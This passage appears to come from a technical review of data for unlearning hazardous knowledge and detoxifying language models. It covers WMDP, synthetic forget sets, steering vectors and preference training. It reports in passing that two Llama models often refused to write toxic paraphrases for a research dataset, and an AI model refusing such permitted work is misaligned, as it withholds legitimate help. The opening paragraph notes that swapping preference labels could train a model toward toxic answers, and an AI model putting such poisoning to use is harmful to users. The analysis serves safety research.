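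Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset could be used maliciously but argue that it adds no new risk, because the text only reflects toxicity that the models already have. This is fair for any single answer, since anyone with the model could generate something similar, but less convincing for the whole dataset, which saves others the work of sorting and filtering thousands of harmful answers. Someone could also swap the labels on preference pairs to train a model to prefer the toxic answers. Anti-experts and fine-tuned generators need protection too, since they can produce far more abuse than any stored dataset contains.

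One of DivDetox's eleven categories is the sexual exploitation of children. Kirk and colleagues say that illegal content, such as child abuse and terrorism material, probably needs safeguards beyond their general guidelines. Zhao and colleagues' ethics statement describes no safeguards specific to child sexual exploitation. Producing or keeping such text may be a crime in some countries, so a developer would need legal advice before including the category, or could leave it out of the generated data.

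## Generating forget sets for hazardous knowledge

Examples of hazardous knowledge are harder to collect than examples of abuse, because most readers recognise an insult but it takes a specialist to tell which passages in a biology paper would help an attacker. A forget set that gathered the most dangerous details would itself be hazardous. Developers can use documents chosen by experts or have a language model write the text.

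### How experts built WMDP

Most research on removing hazardous knowledge uses WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of test questions with accompanying forget sets. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants worked out how a language model might help an attacker in each field, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive material to comply with US export controls. Developing the questions cost more than $200,000.

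The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous knowledge, lies close to it or forms one part of it. Li and colleagues deliberately left out the most dangerous knowledge itself, assuming that a model without the surrounding knowledge will also lack much of the dangerous part. They chose mainly offensive topics, because removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures could hurt legitimate users. They accept that much of the surrounding knowledge has good uses too, especially in cybersecurity, and suggest giving approved professionals the original model and everyone else the unlearned one.

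The forget sets consist of existing documents. According to Zhu and colleagues, the WMDP team defined the threats, chose which subfields to cover, found good databases and filtered them for relevant text. The biosecurity set contains papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. The cybersecurity set contains passages that a keyword search found on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The approach is slow because each new field needs its own specialists, sources and decisions about what knowledge to keep. Zhu and colleagues say that it may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the published figure is for the benchmark's questions, not the forget sets. The keyword search presumably took much less expert time than writing the questions.

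Researchers still use these sets. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) pairs them with WikiText, a retain set of Wikipedia articles, as Zhu and colleagues do. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%, but so would a model that unlearning has broken.

### Writing a textbook to forget

Zhu and colleagues developed a method that needs only the name of a field. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, writes a textbook about the field in stages:

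1. It names 10 subdomains.
2. For each subdomain, it lists 20 points for each of four kinds of reader: elementary school pupils, high school pupils, undergraduates and PhD students. This gives 10 × 20 × 4 = 800 points.
3. It writes five chapters about each point, or 4,000 chapters in total.
4. Software splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

The last step keeps an average of five sentences per chapter. Length is a crude criterion, since a long sentence need not contain important knowledge. It probably also favours the chapters for advanced readers, because sentences written for children tend to be short.

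Much of the resulting text is harmless. One published extract from the biosecurity set describes the place of tea in daily life in many Asian countries. An extract from the cybersecurity set explains how a security team learns from an incident, which is defensive knowledge that Li and colleagues tried to preserve.

To compare forget sets, Zhu and colleagues combine forgetting and collateral damage into one utility score:

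$$U = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

Here $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the hazardous questions, and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests (MMLU, GSM8K and TriviaQA). Take Mistral-7B and RMU, the method that pushes the model's activations on forget text towards a meaningless point. The expert biosecurity set reduced accuracy from 0.675 to 0.309, so

$$S_f = \frac{0.309-0.675}{0.675} = -54.2\%$$

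The reported $S_r$ is −5.2%, which gives a utility of 27.1 − 2.6 = 24.5. The textbook set reduced hazardous accuracy by the same amount but harmed general performance more, with an $S_r$ of −9.4%, so its utility is 22.4.

The true gap may be smaller. The three general scores in the same table imply average losses of only 3.2% for the expert set and 3.6% for the textbook, which would give utilities of 25.5 and 25.3. Another oddity is that, for Llama 3 with RMU, the table lists an MMLU score of about 0.597 for all four biosecurity forget sets, compared with 0.638 for the original model, even though one of those sets removed no hazardous knowledge. Differences of a few points between forget sets therefore deserve little weight.

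The gap is much larger for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with RMU, where the expert set scores 28.35 and the textbook 15.54. The expert set reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 0.710 to 0.278, but the textbook reduced it only to 0.492. The reported $S_r$ of +0.3% indicates that the textbook did no general damage, so the problem was incomplete removal. The utility score doesn't distinguish between these two problems. A model that lost 60% of its hazardous accuracy and 30% of its general ability would score 15, almost the same as the model trained on the textbook.

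Zhu and colleagues also tested two other unlearning methods. Representation rerouting (RR) trains the model so that its activations on forget text no longer resemble the original ones. Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains it to write as if it were unfamiliar with the subject. For comparison with the textbook, they made a "keyword" set by having GPT-4o-mini list key facts about a field, and a "filter" set by selecting documents from large text collections. They also tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels, using excerpts from the books in place of an expert set. Averaging their utility scores over the two models and three methods gives:

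| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert set or original text | 22.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Keyword | 8.7 | 14.1 | not tested |
| Filter | 14.5 | 7.4 | not tested |

In biosecurity, the expert set clearly did better than the textbook. The textbook's lead in cybersecurity comes from one combination, Mistral with RR, where the expert set reduced the score for grade-school mathematics from 0.502 to 0.037. In the other five combinations, the expert set averages 17.6 and the textbook averages 16.8. The large lead for Harry Potter is also uncertain, because two of the textbook's six rows repeat the test scores listed for the novels.

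The filter sets were weak baselines because their selection criteria, "Biology" and "Computer Science", are much broader than biosecurity and cybersecurity. A model that unlearns biology in general will lose a lot of useful knowledge. With Mistral and RR, the filter set for biosecurity reduced the MMLU score from 0.596 to 0.286, close to random guessing.

Unlearning the expert-selected sets also damaged ordinary knowledge as well as hazardous knowledge. With Mistral and RMU, accuracy on college biology fell from 0.729 to 0.604 after unlearning the expert set and to 0.660 after unlearning the textbook. For Llama 3, accuracy on the computer security questions in MMLU, a general exam, fell from 0.770 to 0.250 with the expert cybersecurity set and to 0.293 with the textbook.

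### How much the variety helps

The subdomains, points and reader levels are meant to make the text more varied. To test this, Zhu and colleagues removed them one after another, until GPT-4o-mini was writing chapters from only the name of the field. They measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which counts the word sequences that texts in a set share, so a higher score means less variety.

| Version of the textbook | Biosecurity: Self-BLEU | Utility | Cybersecurity: Self-BLEU | Utility | Harry Potter: Self-BLEU | Utility |
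|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.758 | 17.8 | 0.811 | 17.3 | 0.778 | 28.1 |
| No points | 0.880 | 13.5 | 0.880 | 17.4 | – | – |
| No points or reader levels | 0.899 | 12.7 | 0.903 | 17.8 | – | – |
| Name of the field only | 0.930 | 14.2 | 0.930 | 16.9 | 0.913 | 21.7 |

Each step made the text more varied. The full method also had the highest utility in biosecurity and Harry Potter, but variety made almost no difference in cybersecurity.

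Even in biosecurity, the benefit depends on the unlearning method. With RMU, the simplest textbook scored higher than the full one for both Mistral (26.8 against 22.4) and Llama 3 (20.3 against 15.5). The full method's advantage comes mostly from Llama 3 with RR, where it scored 21.4 against 5.0 for the simplest version. Across the other five combinations of model and unlearning method, the full method scored only 1.1 points higher on average. Zhu and colleagues suggest that greater diversity may improve unlearning, and the evidence hardly supports a stronger claim.

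Relevance to the field doesn't predict how well a forget set works very well either. Zhu and colleagues had two large language models compare extracts from different forget sets and choose the more relevant one. Both preferred the biosecurity textbook to the expert papers, although the expert papers worked better for unlearning. A technical paper may contain more of what the questions test than a general introduction does, even if it never uses the word "biosecurity".

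### Letting the target model write its own forget set

The knowledge in a textbook generated by GPT-4o-mini may differ from the target model's. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) therefore uses the target model itself to generate the forget set, a method called BiForget. The target model first lists topics in the field. It then answers short questions and writes short passages about each topic at several temperatures, and a filter discards anything off-topic. A further stage uses adversarial probing to elicit knowledge that ordinary questions miss.

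The software decides when to stop the question-and-answer stage by measuring how varied the examples are. Let $h_i$ be a list of numbers that represents the meaning of example $i$. The diversity of $n$ examples is their average distance from one another:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(h_i,h_j)\big)$$

Generation stops when $D$ changes by less than 0.001 between two checks. This saves effort, but a stable average does not prove that the examples cover the field. Suppose 1,000 examples have an average distance of 0.30, and the model then writes ten about a new topic, each at a distance of 0.34 from the rest. The average rises by less than 0.001, so the rule could stop generation just as the model begins to cover the new topic.

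Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using the target model's own text. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the training text whose influence they want to remove, $q$ the distribution of the generated text, and $g$ the average training gradient on each. If similar texts produce similar gradients, then

$$\lVert g(q) - g(p_f)\rVert \le L\,W(q, p_f)$$

where $W$ measures how far apart the two distributions are and $L$ is a constant. They assume that the target model's text is closer to $p_f$ than an outside model's text would be, and conclude that its gradient must also be closer. But the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the assumption holds. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, and a lower limit does not guarantee a smaller error. Limits of 2 and 3, for example, are compatible with errors of 1.5 and 0.5. The case for BiForget therefore depends on experiments.

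Xu and colleagues tested it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with RMU, ELM and their own unlearning method, OBLIVIATE. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and lower is better in the first two columns.

| Unlearning method | Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.1 | 47.2 | 63.8 | 73.1 |
| RMU | Expert | 28.4 | 26.3 | 59.1 | 72.6 |
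| RMU | Textbook | 33.0 | 27.2 | 45.0 | 71.5 |
| RMU | BiForget | 26.5 | 28.6 | 62.7 | 72.6 |
| ELM | Expert | 32.2 | 27.1 | 61.6 | 70.1 |
| ELM | Textbook | 60.2 | 45.3 | 60.1 | 70.2 |
| ELM | BiForget | 29.3 | 33.9 | 57.3 | 70.2 |
| OBLIVIATE | Expert | 32.1 | 25.7 | 61.7 | 64.9 |
| OBLIVIATE | Textbook | 59.2 | 28.0 | 57.5 | 71.3 |
| OBLIVIATE | BiForget | 24.4 | 26.5 | 61.0 | 70.1 |

In biosecurity, BiForget removed more knowledge than the expert set with all three methods. With RMU, both sets brought accuracy close to guessing, so MMLU is the more useful comparison. It fell by 1.1 points with BiForget and 4.7 with the expert set. With ELM, however, BiForget lowered MMLU more than the expert set did.

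With the textbook, Xu and colleagues report a biosecurity accuracy of 33% and an MMLU score of 45% after unlearning. Zhu and colleagues had used the same textbook method, model and unlearning method (RMU), but their biosecurity accuracy fell only to 49%, with an MMLU score of about 60%. Both teams tried several training settings, and the difference could come from tuning alone, because some settings remove more hazardous knowledge but also reduce general ability more.

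BiForget did worse than the expert set in cybersecurity with every method. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of the field. Llama 3 correctly answered 47.2% of the four-option cybersecurity questions and 71.1% of the biosecurity ones. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew about 30% of the cybersecurity answers and 61% of the biosecurity answers. Weak knowledge alone should not be a problem, since the model has less to forget. But a model can sometimes recognise the right answer without being able to write an accurate passage about the subject, and BiForget would miss that knowledge.

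A more knowledgeable outside model does not clearly produce better forget sets. In cybersecurity, the textbook generated by GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than BiForget when unlearning with RMU, slightly worse with OBLIVIATE and much worse with ELM.

Zhu and colleagues had already tested whether a model should write its own forget set, using their textbook method with RR. When Mistral unlearned biosecurity knowledge, its own textbook had a utility of 29.0, compared with 21.5 for GPT-4o-mini's. But when Llama 3 was the target, its own textbook scored only 12.7, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o-mini's and 18.1 for Mistral's. Llama 3's textbook was also the worst of the three when Mistral was the target. Which model wrote the textbook therefore seems to have mattered more than whether that model was also the target.

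Llama 3's problem was specific to biosecurity, since its Harry Potter textbook worked as well as the others. Its safety training may have made it cautious about the subject, though nobody has tested this. The same model wrote an effective biosecurity set for BiForget, so short questions and adversarial probing may work better than asking it for a textbook. However, the two experiments used different unlearning methods, so they are hard to compare directly.

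BiForget can also target single facts. The target model rephrases each statement in different styles so that unlearning doesn't just suppress one wording. Xu and colleagues tested this on TOFU, an existing unlearning benchmark about fictitious authors, which scores forgetting quality from 0 to 1. When the goal was to forget 1% of the authors, rephrasing raised the score from 0.27 to 0.33 with NPO, from 0.77 to 0.79 with RMU, and from 0.08 to 0.92 with OBLIVIATE. When the goal was to forget 10%, the score with OBLIVIATE rose only from 0.81 to 0.82.

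### Forgetting what the model never knew

A forget set can contain facts that the target model never learned. *Confess What You Know* shows that trying to remove them can cause considerable collateral damage.

The experiment also used TOFU. For each of 20 fictitious authors, the researchers took 15 questions with their answers and divided them into equal groups. The model learned ten of the answers, but the request to forget covered only five of these. The other five answers were new to the model. In one run, gradient ascent removed only the five known facts in the request. In another, the forget set also included the five unknown ones. The table gives the average probability that the model assigned to the correct answers:

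| Model | Known facts in the request | Known facts left out of the request | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| After 60 steps, known facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| After 60 steps, known and unknown facts | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

Adding the unknown facts to the forget set hardly improved the intended forgetting, but it did much more damage to what the model knew about other authors. The damage to the model's written answers was smaller. Their overlap with the correct answers about these other authors was 0.609 with the unknown facts and 0.640 without them.

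The cause lies in the gradients. Let $g_{\text{known}}$ and $g_{\text{unknown}}$ be the average gradients of the loss on the known and unknown facts, and $g_{\text{retain}}$ the average gradient on the text that the model should still handle well. When the forget set contains equal numbers of both, one step of gradient ascent at a learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on the retained text by approximately

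$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_{\text{known}}, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_{\text{unknown}}, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle$$

Each term is large when a step that makes the model worse at the forget examples also makes it worse at the retained text. The term for the unknown facts was much larger throughout the experiment. When a model has memorised a fact, the gradient can act on whatever stores that fact. If it has not, there is nothing specific to remove, so the gradient acts on abilities the model uses for all its answers, such as producing a plausible name or date. Unknown answers also produce especially large steps, because in gradient ascent the gradient is largest for unlikely tokens.

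The same pattern appeared in larger forget sets that language models wrote about these authors. In a set of freely recalled questions and answers, 91% of the items were unknown to the target model, and the loss on the retained text rose by 3.53. The paper's own method keeps only answers that the target model reproduces consistently. With that set, the loss rose by 0.11, although 54% of the items were still unknown to the model. The sets also differ in other ways, so unknown items may not account for the whole difference in loss.

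This is a reason to be careful when using text from an outside model to unlearn hazardous knowledge. GPT-4o-mini may well include details that a 7-billion-parameter model never learned. The damage could be smaller with RMU, because its loss has a finite target, but the experiments did not test RMU or any hazardous subject. A developer could reduce the risk by turning each passage into questions and keeping only the passages whose questions the target model can answer.

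Leaving facts out of a forget set causes the opposite problem. In the run with only known facts, the probability of the facts left out of the request fell to 0.624, hardly lower than the 0.658 for facts about other authors. Apart from the general damage, forgetting some facts about an author therefore did not spread to other facts about the same author. This result suggests that a forget set has to include nearly everything the model should forget.

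### How little text can be enough

Experiments on WMDP suggest the opposite. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, report that the source for the WMDP forget sets contains about 25,000 articles, but standard RMU training uses only the first 600. They tested whether an even smaller random sample could serve as a coreset, a small part of a dataset that works as well as the whole. They ran the tests on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and averaged the 5% figures over five random samples.

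| Method and field | Hazardous accuracy before | Full forget set | Random 5% | MMLU, full set | MMLU, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biosecurity | 64.7 | 30.5 | 28.0 | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 44.5 | 26.4 | 26.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| NPO, biosecurity | 64.7 | 25.9 | 27.5 | 52.2 | 54.1 |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 44.5 | 31.8 | 32.8 | 56.8 | 57.2 |

The original MMLU score was 58.5. Unlearning with a twentieth of the forget set was about as effective as using the whole set, and did not consistently cause more damage. Choosing the sample by any of three more elaborate methods gave little or no improvement over choosing it at random.

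The small samples save data rather than computing time, because the model has to train on them repeatedly. RMU normally makes one pass through the full set. With a 1% sample, it needed more than 70 passes to reach a similar result, so the model processed almost as much text in total.

Five percent of 600 articles would be 30. If a field had 25 equally common topics, a random sample of that size would miss about seven of them on average. Yet the models scored close to chance on the whole test, so forgetting must have spread well beyond the sampled text. The result for fictitious authors was very different.

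Pal and colleagues think that a few technical keywords account for most of the unlearning effect. They had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words in the sampled articles most closely related to biosecurity, then unlearned only those words, in their original order. After 300 passes, unlearning the keywords had most of the effect of unlearning the full articles. When given the beginning of a passage from the forget set to complete, the unlearned models produced a string of symbols or repeated words, even for a passage about ordinary medical microbiology.

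These results suggest that unlearning taught the models to break down whenever certain vocabulary appears. Articles in one field share much of their vocabulary, so training on a few can have much the same effect as training on many. Facts about an author's life have little in common, so each must be in the forget set. Pal and colleagues likewise suspect that WMDP works with so little data because its articles are closely related, and say the effect might shrink considerably if the examples were independent. The choice of unlearning method may also matter, since the experiment with unknown facts used gradient ascent.

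Reliance on keywords would explain why a textbook with harmless passages can still remove hazardous knowledge, and why cybersecurity textbooks with more varied text worked no better. However, it makes the unlearning less precise, because harmless and hazardous writing about a field share many words. In some tests, models that had unlearned with the small samples also recovered the lost knowledge more readily after further training on unrelated data.

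The work on damaged forget sets by Wang and colleagues supports the keyword explanation. They used the WMDP biosecurity set with RMU on the same Zephyr model, which answered 63.9% of the questions correctly before unlearning. Accuracy fell to 32.3% with the original text, 33.8% with 30% of the tokens masked, and 31.4% with text rewritten by the target model. MMLU scores were nearly identical throughout. Unlearning only the words that a language model picked as most important also gave results similar to using the full text.

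Text from commercial models may also carry watermarks. Weak watermarks made no difference. A strong one, which noticeably distorted word choice, left accuracy at 37.6%. That text had become repetitive and ungrammatical, so the poor wording may have mattered more than the watermark.

Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on damaged text and models trained on the original text gave wrong answers to largely the same questions, with an overlap of more than 93%. Much of this overlap could be due to chance. If the overlap is the share of one model's errors that the other repeats, two models that each answered 68% of the questions wrongly at random would have an overlap of 68%. But 93% is well above that, so the damaged text probably removed much the same knowledge as the original.

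A small or imperfect forget set can therefore be enough to lower a WMDP score, but it may not be enough for a field whose dangerous facts share little vocabulary. A developer could check by leaving a few topics out of the forget set and testing the unlearned model on questions about them. If it still answers well, the forget set needs wider coverage.

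## Separating toxicity from useful ability

Abusive comments consist mostly of ordinary language, so a method that simply reverses what a model learns from them also weakens the model's grammar, knowledge of the subject and ability to follow instructions.

Klein and Nabi (2024) showed in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* that training a model only against toxicity can destroy its ability to produce meaningful text. They trained Mistral-7B only to make toxic sentences less likely. The toxic share of its continuations of hateful prompts fell from 33.1% to zero, because the model now produced meaningless strings of single characters.

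The change that toxic examples make to a model can be thought of as a sum:

$$\Delta_{\text{toxic}} = \Delta_{\text{shared}} + \Delta_{\text{harm}}$$

A developer wants to reverse only $\Delta_{\text{harm}}$, but nobody can observe the two parts separately. Researchers therefore use harmless text to estimate the shared part. They can pair each toxic example with a harmless one, subtract the shared part from the weights after training, or train on harmless text while removing the harm.

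### Pairs that differ only in toxicity

An ideal pair would be two sentences with the same meaning, length and style, only one of which is toxic. Human-written pairs like those in ParaDetox are expensive, so *CausalDetox* used Vicuna-13B to generate a dataset called ParaTox. The model wrote a toxic paraphrase and a polite one for each of about 6,500 sentences from ToxiGen and 14,200 from Implicit Hate, a collection of tweets labelled for indirect hatred. *CausalDetox* also tried two Llama models, but they often refused to write the toxic versions. Vicuna produced a usable toxic paraphrase for 88% of the ToxiGen sentences and nearly all of the tweets. Only blank, irrelevant or nonsensical text was counted as unusable, so some of the "toxic" paraphrases may be harmless.

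*CausalDetox* uses the pairs to steer the model while it writes. It works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier words. Let $z(x)$ be the output of one head for sentence $x$. The software computes the average difference between the polite and toxic halves of the pairs,

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z(\text{polite}_i) - z(\text{toxic}_i)\big),$$

and adds $\alpha\sigma v$ to the head's output at every step. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\sigma$ adjusts for how much the head's output normally varies.

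The subtraction cancels whatever the two halves of a pair have in common. Suppose 60% of the toxic sentences in an unpaired dataset were about immigration, compared with 20% of the polite ones. The vector $v$ would then also point away from immigration, and the steered model would tend to avoid the subject even in a harmless conversation. With matched pairs, immigration is equally common in the toxic and polite sentences, so it doesn't affect $v$.

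The average difference equals the average of the polite sentences minus the average of the toxic ones, so it does not matter which polite sentence is paired with which toxic one. For this kind of steering, a developer could therefore use two sets of unpaired sentences, as long as both have the same mix of subjects and styles. Preference training does depend on the pairing, because it computes its loss pair by pair.

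One of the paper's tests seems to contradict this. A refined version of the method, which builds a separate vector for each prompt from the 256 most similar pairs, reduced Llama-3-8B's average toxicity score from 0.250 to 0.173. When the researchers shuffled the polite halves of the pairs, the score was 0.248, almost as high as without steering. *CausalDetox* concludes that the benefit depends on matching the meanings. But its formula for this test shuffles the polite sentences only among the 256 pairs and weights them all equally, so the vector should not have changed. Perhaps the researchers drew the replacements from the whole dataset. If so, the test shows that the two halves must cover the same subjects, not that every sentence needs its own partner.

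The simpler version, which uses one fixed vector per head, gave these results on prompts from the ToxiGen part of ParaTox. Detoxify scored the toxicity, and GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics.

| Model | Toxicity, before → after | Perplexity, before → after | GSM8K, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.250 → 0.183 | 13.0 → 13.0 | 51.4% → 46.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.178 → 0.139 | 12.2 → 13.1 | 46.0% → 40.5% |
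| Mistral-7B | 0.159 → 0.121 | 9.4 → 10.8 | 64.3% → 59.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.256 → 0.152 | 9.5 → 10.3 | 75.0% → 71.5% |

Toxicity fell by between a fifth and two fifths. *CausalDetox* describes the mathematics losses as consistently low and concludes that the selected heads are largely separate from those used for reasoning. That seems too generous, because Vicuna gave 12% fewer correct answers and Llama 9% fewer, although Llama's perplexity did not change. Arithmetic has no obvious connection with abuse, so a vector that contained only toxicity should not have affected it.

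A test that switched off heads completely also suggests that toxicity and useful ability are mixed. *CausalDetox* selects heads by estimating how far each is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity. Switching off the 36 highest-ranked of Llama's 1,024 or so heads reduced toxicity by 16% but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 16.1, so these heads also help the model predict ordinary text. Switching off 36 heads chosen because a simple classifier could best detect toxicity from them reduced toxicity by only 4% and raised perplexity to 30.5. A head that contains information about toxicity is therefore not necessarily a good one to change.

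There is better evidence that the subject matter cancels. A vector computed from ToxiGen sentences reduced Llama's toxicity on ParaDetox prompts from 0.475 to 0.363, nearly the same as the 0.364 reached with a vector computed from ParaDetox itself. With Mistral, however, the ToxiGen vector achieved only about half the reduction of the ParaDetox vector.

Stronger steering eventually makes the model much less fluent. With 72 heads and double the usual strength, Llama's toxicity on ParaDetox prompts fell to 0.01, but its fluency, as rated by GPT-4o-mini on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.47 to 0.45. At the usual strength, toxicity fell less in human ratings than in the classifier's scores. Two of the researchers rated 60 outputs from each system without knowing which system had produced them. The toxic share fell from 24.0% to 18.4%, a difference of about three outputs in 60.

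### Training on matched paraphrases

Klein and Nabi had earlier used matched sentences to change the weights. They took harmless statements from a version of ToxiGen and had an uncensored Vicuna write several neutral and several toxic paraphrases of each. Their method compares the perplexities of the paraphrases. Let $P$ be the neutral paraphrases of one statement, $N$ the toxic ones, $\phi(x)$ the perplexity of paraphrase $x$, and $c$ the average perplexity of the neutral ones. The loss is

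$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\sum_{x \in P} e^{-|\phi(x)-c|}}{\sum_{x \in P} e^{-|\phi(x)-c|} + \alpha \sum_{x \in N} e^{-|\phi(x)-c|}}$$

where $\alpha$, set to about 1, is the weight of the toxic paraphrases. The loss is small when the neutral paraphrases have similar perplexities and the toxic ones have very different perplexities. If the single neutral paraphrase of a statement has a perplexity of 10 and the single toxic one 12, the loss is 0.13. Raising the toxic one to 15 reduces the loss to 0.007. If the model can't predict language at all, the two perplexities are no longer far apart in any systematic way, so destroying the model is not an easy way to reduce the loss.

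But the formula measures distance in both directions, so a toxic paraphrase with a perplexity of 8 also gives a loss of 0.13. Training can reduce that loss by making the paraphrase even more likely. This was probably uncommon, because toxic sentences had higher perplexity on average than harmless ones even before training. Still, a developer using this loss should check for toxic paraphrases that already have low perplexity.

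Klein and Nabi compared versions of the training on Mistral-7B. They used HateBERT to classify the continuations and a similarity score to measure how close the continuations were in meaning to the hateful prompt.

| Training data | Toxic continuations | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 0.48 |
| Neutral paraphrases only | 65.1% | 0.77 |
| Toxic paraphrases only | 0.0% | 0.08 |
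| One neutral and one toxic | 17.2% | 0.50 |
| Several of each | 4.3% | 0.40 |

Neither toxic nor neutral paraphrases work alone. Training on only neutral paraphrases taught the model to restate its input, so it repeated the hateful prompts more often. Using several paraphrases of each kind worked much better than using one of each, perhaps because a single toxic and neutral pair also differs in accidental ways that average out over several paraphrases.

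The model kept most of its other abilities. Its GSM8K score fell from 35% to 34% and its TriviaQA score from 71% to 68%. The same method may have damaged Llama-2-7B. Its toxic continuations fell from 76.9% to 11.4%, but similarity also fell, from 0.84 to 0.24, and Klein and Nabi associate values of 0.3 or lower with degenerate text. They tested only the Mistral models on general benchmarks.

Training Mistral with DPO, the standard preference method, left 7.4% of continuations toxic. Results varied by about three percentage points between DPO runs, so the new loss may have only a small advantage over DPO.

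### When a rewrite changes the meaning

Polite paraphrases work best for insults. If someone calls an essay garbage, a polite version can still say that it is bad. In ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, the harm often lies in the claim itself, so a polite paraphrase either stays hateful or drops the claim and changes the meaning. Making a sentence toxic can also change its meaning. Just over half of the sentences used for ParaTox were originally harmless, and Vicuna may have had to add hostile claims to make them toxic.

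Steering with these pairs can therefore change the claims in a model's output as well as the tone. In an example in *CausalDetox*, Llama continues a sexist opening with text that supports it, while the steered model generates a better continuation that describes the idea as outdated.

The problem is more serious when rewriting removes legitimate criticism. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) has models write their own preference pairs for DPO. A model first lists the 50 words that appear most often in the parts of its output that it considers toxic. It then continues prompts from ToxiGen. Whenever it writes a listed word, the software pauses generation and asks the model whether the text so far is toxic. If the model answers yes, it rewrites the text and continues from the new version. The toxic text and its rewrite form a pair.

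The rewriting instructions call for positive language that focuses on growth and potential rather than criticism. In one worked example, a rude statement that an idea won't work becomes a suggestion that it "might need some refinement." The rewrite removes both the insult and the judgment that the idea will fail. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to encourage people when it should warn them.

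The pairs seem to change the meaning more than human rewrites do. Zhang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.79 between the two halves of their pairs, compared with 0.93 for ParaDetox. They attribute the lower score to rewriting whole sentences for fluency instead of replacing single words. That partly explains the gap, but similarity scores can't distinguish a thorough rewording from a changed claim. For example, a sentence and its negation may score highly because they share most of their words.

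The trained models were considerably less toxic on 4,000 other ToxiGen prompts. The table shows the share of responses that Perspective API scored above 0.5, and the models' accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Model | Toxic: original | Toxic: trained on ParaDetox | Toxic: trained on own pairs | MMLU: original → own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% | 47.5% → 47.6% |
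| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 46.0% → 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 8.0% | 35.3% → 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 13.7% | 60.5% → 63.2% |

The comparison with ParaDetox is partly unfair. For three of the four models, Zhang and colleagues trained on the models' own pairs at ten times the learning rate they used for ParaDetox. For Llama-3-8B, they used a slightly lower learning rate and fewer pairs than for ParaDetox, yet the model's own pairs still worked better. The models' own pairs also came from the same dataset as the test prompts, which would help any method.

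The benefit was much smaller on a different dataset. When Llama-3.2-3B continued ParaDetox sentences, training on its own ToxiGen pairs reduced toxic responses from 9.2% to 7.3%, a drop of a fifth, compared with three quarters on ToxiGen. The prompts differ, and ParaDetox prompts produced less toxicity before training, but the result suggests that the model learned to avoid a particular kind of abuse.

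The MMLU results are reassuring but hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues measured 66% for Llama-3-8B before its instruction training, but it scored only 46% here. With scores this far below normal, a gain of a few points may mean only that the model gives its answers in the expected format more often. GSM8K scores fell by only one point for Llama-3.1 and rose by one for Qwen. Neither test would show that a model had become reluctant to criticise.

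Perplexity more than doubled for two models, from 1.9 to 4.4 for Llama-3.1 and from 2.1 to 4.8 for Qwen. This increase may not mean the models were damaged, since a perplexity near 2 on generated text means that the text was extremely predictable, perhaps because the original models repeated the prompts. Training on ParaDetox also raised perplexity for both models.

Detoxification should also leave a model able to recognise abuse, since developers use language models to moderate content. Llama-3.2-3B kept this ability after detoxification. Its accuracy in identifying hateful tweets rose from 76% to 84%, but its AUC, the chance of ranking a hateful tweet above a harmless one, rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore probably comes from a change in how readily the model labels tweets as hateful, rather than from an improvement in telling hateful tweets from harmless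 ones.

### Removing the shared part after training

A developer who has toxic text but no matched pairs can try to separate toxicity from useful ability in the model's weights. Subtracting a whole task vector also removes the useful abilities it contains. Two methods from 2023 and 2024 are designed to subtract only the harmful part.

In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) present Ext-Sub, short for "extraction before subtraction". They trained two adapters (small sets of weights added to a frozen model) for LLaMA-7B. The "expert" adapter learned to follow ordinary instructions, and the "anti-expert" learned from toxic text. The method compares the two adapters row by row. Let $v^+$ be a row of the expert's weight matrix and $v^-$ the same row of the anti-expert's, with hats marking vectors scaled to length 1.

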